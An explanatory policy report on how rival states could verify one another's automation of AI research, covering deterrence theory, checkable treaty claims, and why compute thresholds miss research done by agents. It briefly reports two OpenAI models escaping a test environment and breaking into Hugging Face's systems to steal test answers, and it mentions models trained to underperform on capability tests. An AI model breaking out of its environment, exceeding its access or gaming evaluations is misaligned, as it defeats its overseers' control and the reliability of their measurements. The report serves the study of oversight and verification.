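# How rival states could verify each other's automation of AI research

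## What AI research automation is and why a rival state would want to see it

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to develop AI, including writing code, running experiments, choosing research directions and approving results. Leading AI companies already use their own models for a good part of this work. Some proposed treaties would have states limit this automation, and one much-discussed theory of deterrence would have them react to it. Both approaches require a government to find out what happens inside another country's AI companies, which is difficult because research done by software leaves little for an outsider to see.

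### How models help to build their successors

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for any input. Training is the computation that sets or changes those weights. For the largest models, it uses many thousands of specialised chips in data centres, often for months. Inference is running a trained model to produce output, such as an answer to a customer's question or a draft of a computer program.

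An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a long task by itself. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to make some training code run faster. The agent reads the code, changes it, runs a test, looks at the result and tries again, perhaps for hours with nobody watching. The agent itself uses only inference, even though its work improves training, so anyone who tries to detect AI research by looking for training will miss a lot of it.

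A company can automate its AI research with a model it hasn't released. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the public ever gets access. The company trains a new model and gives it to its own staff first. Agents running on that model write and test changes to the training code, produce data and run small experiments. Staff choose the changes that worked and use them in the next training run, and the resulting model replaces the old one as the in-house tool. As agents take over more of the choosing, fewer people are involved in the process.

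How far AI research has been automated depends on where one draws the line. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published research in June 2026 showing that Claude was writing the large majority of the code that went into its own codebase, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Full autonomy, in which a model trains its own successor from end to end, is a further step. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, expected in May 2026 that this would happen "within a year or two". In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) thought it would be easier with a model below the frontier, because the best models cost far more and depend on many people working very hard. The progression between these two levels of automation is gradual and has no obvious threshold, which makes it hard to write a rule.

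In July 2026, outsiders learned about an internal OpenAI model only because of a security failure. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. One had just gone on sale. The other, according to Nolan, was a research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release. Hugging Face caught the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. A foreign government watching from outside would not have worked out what the models were doing any faster than OpenAI did.

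### Why a rival would worry

Part of the worry is speed. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use the term "intelligence recursion" for fully autonomous AI research, as opposed to today's AI-assisted research. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.) They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, which by naive multiplication equals a million researchers. They then assume a much more modest tenfold speed-up overall, which would still fit ten years of AI development into one.

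These numbers are illustrative, not measurements. The gap between a million and ten leaves plenty of room for bottlenecks, such as the supply of chips for running experiments. But even at a tenfold pace, a rival would have much less warning. A government that noticed after three months would already be two and a half years behind, measured at the ordinary pace of progress.

A rival would also want to see this automation because the lead it creates can be hidden. Radar can detect a new missile when a country flies it, but a company whose internal model has improved enormously can keep selling the old one. A rival who judges the company by its products will see nothing unusual.

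Hendrycks and colleagues describe two outcomes a rival might fear. The leading state might keep control of the AI it builds and use it to gain what they call a strategic monopoly on power, for example through weapons that cancel out other countries' nuclear deterrents. Or it might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, including countries that had no part in the race. The second outcome requires no hostile intent, only a government willing to gamble, and Hendrycks and colleagues think officials who dread falling behind could come to accept a double-digit percentage chance of disaster.

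The concern also appears in a White House national security memorandum on AI, the European Union's AI Act and the leading companies' public statements, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues derive a theory of deterrence from these fears. Under mutual assured destruction, neither Cold War superpower dared to strike first, because the other could still destroy it in return. In their theory, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that bids for dominance through AI has to expect its rivals to disable the project before it is finished.

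They describe a ladder of possible actions that starts with espionage. The next rung is covert sabotage, in which an insider tampers with a model's weights or hackers quietly spoil a training run so that the finished model performs worse than expected. Open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply come next, followed by physical attacks on the building. The top rung is broader hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

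The authors present this mainly as a description of the current situation and only secondarily as advice. They argue that sabotage is easy and protecting against it is hard. No one can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Burying it could make construction take three to five times as long, which would give the rival years to interfere. Even at a buried site, a foreign service can recruit employees and attack the software.

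The comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence is weakest on what triggers a response. Nobody can overlook a nuclear strike, but a state can misjudge whether a rival's AI research programme has reached the stage that calls for a response. If it misses the programme, it won't act on its threat of sabotage. It could also mistake an ordinary commercial service for automated AI research and attack a data centre that was answering customers' questions. This second mistake does lasting damage to deterrence, because a state that expects to be attacked whatever it does has no reason to hold back. Deterrence therefore also requires that rivals can see when a state is holding back.

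Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable use. They suggest that the threat of sabotage gives each side leverage to demand inspections, so that states don't have to rely on espionage alone to tell the two apart. Their model is the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let one another fly unarmed aircraft over their territory to show they were not hiding military deployments.

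They are fairly optimistic about espionage, writing that a single unpatched flaw in the messaging program Slack or in the iPhone is enough to spy on most AI companies. That may have been true in early 2025, but it is a weak basis for a lasting verification regime, because a company that knows it is a target can move its most sensitive work onto a closed network, and a flaw stops being useful once somebody fixes it.

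A treaty needs the same visibility. The same three authors dismiss a voluntary halt to AI development because, without verification, any treaty would be "toothless", since each side would fear the other's secret work and continue its own. But a treaty requires a different standard of evidence. A government can threaten or sabotage a rival based on intelligence it will never show to anyone. If it wants third countries to agree that a treaty partner is cheating, it needs evidence it can show them.

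### Verification in a nuclear case

Verification means checking whether a state keeps its promises. The party that checks is the verifier, and the one whose claim it checks is the inspected state. In a mutual agreement, each state plays both roles. Most of the vocabulary comes from nuclear and chemical arms control, and North Korea's dispute with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1992 and 1993 illustrates nearly all of it.

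North Korea had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to build any and accept checks by the IAEA. In May 1992 it submitted a formal declaration of its nuclear sites and materials. It reported separating plutonium, which can be used in bombs, only once, in 1990, and only about 90 grams.

Inspectors then went to the declared sites to count, measure and take samples. Scheduled visits to declared sites are generally called routine inspections, although the IAEA calls the first visits that test a new declaration ad hoc inspections. The samples did not match the declaration, because their chemistry pointed to several rounds of plutonium separation over a number of years.

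Meanwhile, American satellites had photographed two sites near the declared plant that looked like nuclear waste stores and were not in the declaration. Satellites are the standard example of national technical means, the intelligence tools a state uses without the other side's permission. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to enter both sites, calling this a special inspection. The better-known term is challenge inspection, from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a member that suspects a breach demand a prompt visit to a particular place in another member's territory. North Korea refused the IAEA's request and in March announced that it was leaving the treaty. In April the IAEA's board found it in breach of its obligations and referred the matter to the UN Security Council.

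Inspectors have to check both that a state's declaration is correct and that it is complete. They can confirm everything on the list and still know nothing about a building that was left off it. In North Korea, checking a declared site helped inspectors judge whether the declaration was complete, because samples from the site showed that something was missing and satellite pictures suggested where to look. But the inspectors never got inside, and the amount of plutonium North Korea had made could still only be estimated.

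Undeclared AI research is in one respect harder to find than an undeclared plutonium plant, which is at least a separate building. The research can run inside a declared data centre, on declared chips, during hours when those chips would otherwise be serving customers.

### The political position in late 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It warns that these companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. The signers ask the US government to back an international effort to build the technical and governance "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They want it to be possible to slow automated development, specifically, in the future, but do not ask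 any company to slow down now.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reports 1,224 signatures. The signers include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text. Mowshowitz reproduces a rough estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that about 4 per cent of employees across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, with Anthropic far ahead of the other two. SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI, was conspicuously absent. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, complained that the wording played down the danger.

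Anthropic had already called in June for a globally coordinated slowdown or pause, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). No company wants to slow down first. Experts told Nolan that a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less careful rivals, and that the companies want a government-backed way to confirm that a slowdown is really happening. One signer, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, asked for more openness about internal deployment at home and the ability to verify an agreement abroad.

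There is a precedent for building verification tools before there is an agreement to use them. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, cites Project Vela, an American research programme on detecting nuclear explosions that began in 1959, four years before the first treaty to ban some nuclear tests. It also cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites. Amodo makes verification hardware, so it has a commercial interest in the argument, but the history is sound.

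The United States and China now have a channel for talks on AI, but it has little substance so far. In May 2026, after President Trump's visit to China, the Chinese foreign ministry said the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The first round took place in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

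President Xi's state visit to Washington later that month produced written terms on AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists them as the seventh item in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). They set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House published matching terms, using its preferred name for AI, "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither side explained which incidents would count or what it would tell the other. The terms include no limit on AI research, no duty to declare it and no right to inspect it.

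US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans for the dialogue on 10 November. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but they made no commitment to slow development. Testing before release is a sensible subject for a first conversation, but it leaves out the models that matter most here, the ones a company may never release.

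Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But they agreed to map out an action plan for what China calls a constructive relationship of strategic stability, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

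The most specific result came from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision made with AI, according to *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026). That understanding covers the use of force and has no bearing on how either country develops its models. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

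## Turning a rule on research automation into claims that can be checked

Suppose the United States and China went further than they did in 2026 and banned automated AI research. An inspector at an AI company would have no test for compliance, because the engineers there use AI for most of their work and a one-line ban doesn't specify how much is too much.

Existing definitions of research automation don't help an inspector much. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) consider most of a company's research automated once losing its AI agents would hurt productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. That definition is reasonable for discussing the problem, which is all they intended, but nobody can check it because the company would have to do both and compare the effects.

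In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's research and development (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a general request while a person supervises and approves. But Anthropic classified its own work, and a rival government would have to trust that classification.

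States can get around this by breaking the ban into narrower claims about particular chips, programs or people over a particular period, which an inspector could disprove. The table lists six such claims.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared chips: the state has declared all its large stocks of AI chips | Chip makers' sales records match the declaration; inspectors count the same number on site; searches elsewhere find nothing | A data centre missing from the list; chips that left the factory and never turned up | What the chips are doing; stocks too small to declare |
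| Inference only: this site trains no models | Links between chips are too slow for large training runs; sampled jobs give the recorded output when inspectors repeat them | Traffic between chips in a pattern typical of training; hours of computation that nobody can explain | What people do with the output, including AI research |
| Approved model: this service runs only a model on an agreed list | A fingerprint of the loaded weights matches the listed one; a trusted copy gives the same outputs | An output that the listed model would not produce; a second set of weights in memory | What users ask the model to do; better tools that make the same model more capable |
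| No AI development: these agents did no AI development in this period | Complete logs of tasks, code changes and tool use, with no AI development in a random sample | An agent's edit in the training code; an experiment that an agent launched | Agents outside the logs; work that serves two purposes |
| Human approval: named people approved every decision on an agreed list | Signed records that predate each decision; approvers who can explain it unaided | A decision with no signature; an approver who can't say what changed | Decisions missing from the list; whether the approver could really have refused |
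| Capability pace: capability is rising no faster than the parties agreed | Regular tests of every model, including internal ones | A model that scores above the agreed limit | Why capability rose; models that the company hid or trained to underperform |

Most of these claims are easier to refute than to confirm. Finding a single undeclared hall full of chips disproves the claim about declared chips, while confirming it takes repeated searches that find nothing. The claims also depend on one another. Proof that one site runs only inference is of little use if the company is training its next model at an undeclared site.

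A data centre can satisfy the first three claims and still run many agents that are designing the next model. Only the claim about AI development covers that work directly. It is also the hardest to check, because the inspector has to understand what the agents were doing as well as what the chips were doing.

A signature recording human approval is easy to inspect, but it doesn't show whether the approval was meaningful. In 2024 an international group of scientists proposed a red line under which no AI system could improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer and colleagues point out that the criteria for meaningful approval remained unclear. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval without understanding is meaningless. They propose a test like a thesis defence, in which an independent auditor picks a piece of work and questions the people responsible, who must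 answer without help from AI.

An invented case illustrates the test. A five-person team has built software, mostly written by agents, that runs many training experiments and automatically promotes the model with the best score. A reviewer has looked at every change. The team leader explains the design well and tells the auditor that the software leaves out any experiment that stops early. A colleague then opens the code and finds that it gives those experiments the median score of the completed runs, so one of them could win. An inspector who checked only the review records would have found nothing wrong.

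Real review does seem to be declining. Bodkin and colleagues studied open-source AI projects and found that by June 2026 reviewers were leaving 36 per cent as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as they had left on code in early 2024. The rate for changes with no detected AI use had also fallen, to 46 per cent of the early 2024 level, so AI authorship can't fully explain the decline. Such a drop would give an auditor a reason to ask whether reviewers understand less of the code, though it doesn't prove that they do.

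Because the six claims are narrower than the original rule, a company could meet all of them and still automate its research in a way that the negotiators hadn't thought of. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey in which one AI researcher observed that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the runaway progress that people fear.

### What the proposals would limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the strictest of the main proposals. Its goal is to stop anyone from building AI far beyond human ability until it is safe to do so. Its main instrument is a limit on training, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations).

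States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods on an agreed list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Developers could train existing models further, but only up to 10²³ FLOP.

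The training limits determine which chips a state has to declare. Scher and colleagues would require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at half their top speed. At that rate, they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, so a cluster small enough to escape declaration would be poorly suited to a forbidden training run.

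The draft also restricts research itself, including research on training methods that would significantly raise the capability of general-purpose AI or dramatically cut the computation it needs, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips. Some of this research would be illegal, and the rest would continue under monitoring. The restrictions depend on the subject of the research, so they would cover an AI agent's work as well as a person's.

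A verifier of this agreement would therefore rely most on the claims about declared chips and inference-only use, and would need the claim about AI development to check the research ban. The only human approval the agreement requires is the inspectors' consent to a training run, which doesn't cover a company's own decisions. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capability, but the draft sets no such limit because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

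They acknowledge that it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one isn't doing dangerous research. In August 2025 they thought the second problem could wait, because existing models were not obviously capable of speeding up the path to superintelligence. Anthropic's figures from a year later make that view hard to defend.

Their plan for checking the research ban has become outdated for the same reason. They note that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The treaty text on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book Soares co-wrote, would have inspectors interview these people and track where they work. These checks would be much less reassuring if AI agents could do the research while the people stayed where they were supposed to be.

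*AI 2040: Plan A*, a recommendation in the form of a story, takes a more permissive approach. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in July 2026. Kokotajlo explains its principles to the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). Under the plan, states would prohibit rapid acceleration driven by automated research, so that superintelligence arrived around 2040 instead of within a few years. Companies would publish what happens in the data centres where they train frontier models, including their training methods, while data centres that serve customers would stay private.

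The claims to be checked would change as the plan progressed. According to *A short summary of AI 2040* (2026), countries would first declare their chips and pause all new training, probably with checks that data centres were running only inference. Training would later resume in the open. The United States and China would then set a ceiling on capability and raise it together, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes, so the verifier would have to check how fast capability was increasing.

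The plan would also deliberately limit the approved models. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique of the plan, quotes a passage specifying that publicly released AIs "should be bad at AI research". At the training sites, nobody would have to prove that agents did no AI development, because research would be legal there and outsiders could read it. That claim would still matter at the private sites, where a company's research agents could pass for customers.

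Plan A contains no fixed list of forbidden research. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results with models that keep learning while they work. American regulators want to ban the technique, Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents bargain until both countries ban it. Inspectors could check compliance with that ban only after someone had written down what it covered.

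The idea of a lag before a new model may do AI research comes from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. Under such a rule, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. This is one of the paper's options for regulating American companies, though the group also considers these options promising for international use.

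To check the lag, a company has to show both that its research agents ran on an approved, older model and that its newer models did no AI development anywhere. Dates and fingerprints could settle the first claim. For the second, auditors would have to examine a model's activity and decide whether it counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this is doable after some trial and error.

Another of its options would replace part of that judgement with a simpler check. Companies would have to use, for example, at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research. The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, so it would have companies publish the results and nearly all the code from the safety share. A company that used this share to improve its models would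 then be funding work that its competitors could use.

Checking the customer share would require an inference-only claim that also covers who the customer is. An outside firm could buy inference, use it to produce training data and send the data back to the AI company. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposed a conditional rule in 2026. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks, and at what threshold. A company that crossed the threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff into serving customers and building applications, or into making AI and society safer. The institute expects AI could still improve much faster under this rule than it does today.

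The rule has no thresholds yet, so there is nothing to verify. A threshold on the speed of progress would require checking the claim about capability pace, while one on particular activities would require checking the claim about AI development. To confirm that a company had moved resources from research to customers, inspectors would need to know how much of its computing went to customers. The rule works through incentives, so even if a rival discovered that a company had kept its chips on research, the company might not have broken the rule.

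### A hard case: faster chip code

AI chips run small programs called kernels to carry out basic operations, such as multiplying large tables of numbers. Training and inference share many of these operations, and AI models can already write and improve kernels. Clark describes a test in which models optimised code for Huawei's Ascend chips. Software compiled each attempt, checked that it worked and measured its speed. Anthropic's Opus 5 did best, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and the Chinese model GLM-5.3.

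Suppose a company asks an agent to reduce the cost of answering customers, and the agent makes a shared kernel 20 per cent faster. A training run that spent all its time in that kernel would take 83 days instead of 100. Four such improvements in a row would cut it to 48 days.

Five of the six claims could still hold in this case. The company has declared its chips. The site ran only inference, since the agent's tests changed no model's weights, and the agent used an approved model. An engineer understood the change and signed for it. One faster kernel is unlikely to change the results of capability tests. Inspectors couldn't settle the sixth claim, about AI development, even with complete logs, because the logs contain a request to cut the cost of serving customers and code that also speeds up training.

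The proposals would treat the kernel differently. Scher and colleagues' limits on training would usually not cover it, because a faster kernel performs the same total FLOP in less time. Their research ban covers methods that "dramatically" reduce the computing resources needed, and it is unclear whether four gains of 20 per cent would together violate it. Under Plan A, the kernel would become public when the company used it at a training site. Under the lag, auditors would have to rule on the agent's work if its model was less than nine months old. The Institute for Progress wants to encourage companies to serve more customers, so it might well count the same work as a good use of resources.

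Negotiators could avoid arguing about the agent's purpose by making the rule depend on where the code goes. The company would keep its customer-service code and its training code in separate stores, and any agent-written change that entered the training store would count as AI development. An inspector could compare two dated copies of that store, find the new kernel and ask who approved it. This would catch a copied file, but not an engineer who learned the technique from the agent's kernel and wrote a new version by hand.

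## Why counting computing power misses research done by AI agents

An inspector can count chips and the hours they run without having to determine what a piece of code was for. Laws and treaty proposals have relied on this for years, nearly always by setting a threshold on the computation used to train a single model. But research agents can do most of their work without training anything, so a company could automate much of its research and stay below the threshold. However, the agents can't easily avoid running experiments, which use a lot of computation.

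### The case for counting

The computation in a training run is the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the number of seconds. An Nvidia H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would keep about 3,200 of them busy for a year at full speed. In practice chips run slower, and companies don't want to wait a year, so they use more chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. That many chips in one place need a very large building and a great deal of electricity.

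In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way for inspectors to detect forbidden training runs. Each chip would save a fingerprint of the weights in its memory at random moments, and the developer would keep a full record of the training. Inspectors would then check a random sample of chips against the records, and would need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run. Shavit estimated that, in a world with ten million AI chips, 232 inspectors could catch almost any run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within a month of its end, compared with the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

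The method requires many more checks as the runs get smaller, because fewer chips take part in each one. By Shavit's figures, catching runs of about 10²⁶ FLOP among ten million H100s takes around 6,000 checks a year, while catching runs the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, takes 2.4 million.

Other early proposals also concentrated on training. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) described ten methods for finding unauthorised training runs and data centres, including satellite images, customs records and inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) added a way to account for chip use. A data centre would register what its chips had done, the verifier would rerun some of those jobs, and the owner would then show that too few chip-hours were left over for a forbidden training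 run.

These designs were sensible when they appeared, because bigger training runs were the main source of better models and no model could do much research by itself. Even then, Shavit warned that the scheme depended on large-scale training remaining important. Wasil and colleagues left detecting unauthorised uses of AI, including AI research, to future work, and Scher and Thiergart expected that agreements might one day have to cover inference.

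The main legal thresholds, which *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares, have the same gap. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and an American executive order, since revoked, required companies to report models above 10²⁶. Neither rule imposes any duty on inference.

### How research agents stay below a threshold

Agents run on inference, so their work doesn't add to the training compute measured against a threshold, even if they spend a month improving training code. Inference can also substitute for training. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length and makes many attempts.

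*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests adding a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP for models whose later training lets them benefit from heavy inference. This would bring more of the models capable of research under the rules, but inspectors couldn't use it to determine which of those models were doing research.

A threshold on inference would also fail, because customers use so much of it. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using computing power equal to about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, and it split its computing that year roughly evenly between serving users and research and development. Half of those chips, running at only 10 per cent of full speed, would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about 13 days. A limit low enough to catch research agents would therefore shut down ordinary chatbots.

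Agents are also easy to spread across sites. In a large training run, the chips must keep exchanging updates to the weights, which takes very fast connections. Scher and Thiergart thought one of the most promising safeguards was to cap the data flowing in and out of small groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, could have fast links inside it and a link to everything else that is too slow for those updates. Such a cap would make a large distributed training run impractical, but it would barely slow research agents, because they mostly exchange text and code.

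Research done by AI agents doesn't involve one large run for inspectors to find. A training run ends with a set of weights that inspectors can trace back to the computation that produced them, while ten thousand agents leave behind thousands of separate jobs, some of which failed. Shavit's fingerprints of model weights would help little, since a chip holds the same weights whether it is running a research agent or a customer service chatbot.

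Reinforcement learning uses inference as part of training. A model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and software adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, describe the method as inference-heavy for that reason. A company could produce the attempts at a site that runs only inference and send them to another site that updates the weights.

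A treaty could count the agents' attempts as part of training. Inspectors would then have to know which of an agent's outputs the company later trained on, and the company may not choose those outputs until months afterwards. For example, a log of an agent fixing a bug in July could become training data in September.

### The Navier–Stokes effort in numbers

The most detailed public figures for a large agent effort come from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether they allow a fluid that starts out smooth to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. An internal OpenAI model proved that they do. About 10,000 agents worked on the problem at once, and they had a proof 88 hours after the first agents started. By then they had sent 2.7 million messages and written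 about 130 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write.

To write one token, a model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter, meaning each of its weights that it uses for that token. OpenAI hasn't published the number for this model. If it was 100 billion, the writing took

2 × (100 billion parameters) × (130 billion tokens) = 2.6 × 10²² FLOP.

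This computation is about 1/4,000 of a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Over 88 hours, it would occupy about 200 H100s at 40 per cent of full speed, or 800 at 10 per cent. Together, the agents wrote about 410,000 tokens a second. At four characters a token, that is roughly 13 megabits a second, which a home broadband line could carry.

The actual effort was almost certainly much larger than this estimate. Company executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). At $2 per chip-hour, a typical price in 2024, the computing estimated above would cost between $36,000 and $145,000. Reading may account for much of the difference. Agents reread their own notes, messages from other agents and web pages, and a model does about as much arithmetic for each token it reads as for each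 one it writes. The estimate also leaves out any code the agents ran. The table shows how the estimate changes under other assumptions, with the chips running at 40 per cent of full speed.

| Assumption | FLOP | H100s needed for 88 hours | Times below 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only, 100 billion active parameters | 2.6 × 10²² | 200 | 3,800 |
| Writing only, 1 trillion active parameters | 2.6 × 10²³ | 2,100 | 380 |
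| 100 tokens read for each one written, 100 billion active parameters | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 21,000 | 38 |
| $5 million of chip time at $2 an hour | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 28,000 | 28 |

The number of chips is very uncertain and could have been in the tens of thousands. Even then, the effort would have stayed below both the American and European thresholds. It would also have been easy to miss, because 28,000 chips are less than 2 per cent of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 and the work was over in four days. GPT-4.5 took at least 35 times as many chip-hours.

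This was mathematics, where a proof needs no experiments, so it is weak evidence of how much computing power AI research needs in total. But companies now run agents on AI research continuously and at a similar scale. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August 2026. In November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour.

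If 30,000 agents wrote at the Navier–Stokes rate for a year, using a model with 100 billion active parameters, generating their text would take about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the European threshold. Including the text they read could multiply that by a hundred, to more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but a year's inference isn't totaled under either threshold.

### Do experiments hold the agents back?

AI research needs more than text. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Running an experiment often means training two small models, one with a new method and one without, and comparing them. A company does a great deal of this training.

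Denain and Wu estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only 9.6 per cent of this went on the final training runs of the models it released. They put the share at 12.3 per cent for Z.ai and 22.6 per cent for MiniMax, two Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models that were never released. A threshold that applies only to the largest training runs therefore misses most of a company's research computing, even when no AI agents are involved.

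It is less clear how the rest divides between agents and their experiments. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that a leading company automating its research would use 5 to 10 per cent of its computing power to run the AI researchers and 35 per cent for their experiments. There is nothing yet to check this forecast against. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) looked for data on the share of research spending that goes to inference and found none.

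If experiments limit the pace of progress, states could slow automated research by limiting the computing power available for experiments, however many agents a company ran. That limit would slow research much less if clever agents can manage with fewer experiments. Pistillo and colleagues report an estimate from leading researchers that an AI company with a hundredth of its current computing power would probably make less progress than it does today, even if all the most brilliant people in the world worked there. This is a judgement that nobody has tested.

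*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other in AI research, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. It uses figures on staff, wages, chip prices and computing for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. At an elasticity of zero, extra researchers are useless without extra computing power, just as extra drivers are useless without extra lorries. Above one, a company that is short of one input can make up for it with more of the other.

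Estimates of how easily researchers can substitute for computing power in AI research depend on how computing is measured. When it was measured as raw computing power, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, so researchers could replace a good deal of it. When it was measured as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best model, the elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so researchers could replace almost none. The results differ because chips became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, while models grew so fast that a single full-sized experiment became more expensive.

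Suppose labour and computing start out equally important, and agents multiply the labour by 100 while computing stays the same. The research effort then grows about 35-fold if the elasticity of substitution between them is 2.58, and not at all if it is zero.

Neither number deserves much confidence, because there were only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu, lacking data, assumed that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest an experiment that gives teams random amounts of labour and computing or, much more cheaply, a survey asking research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

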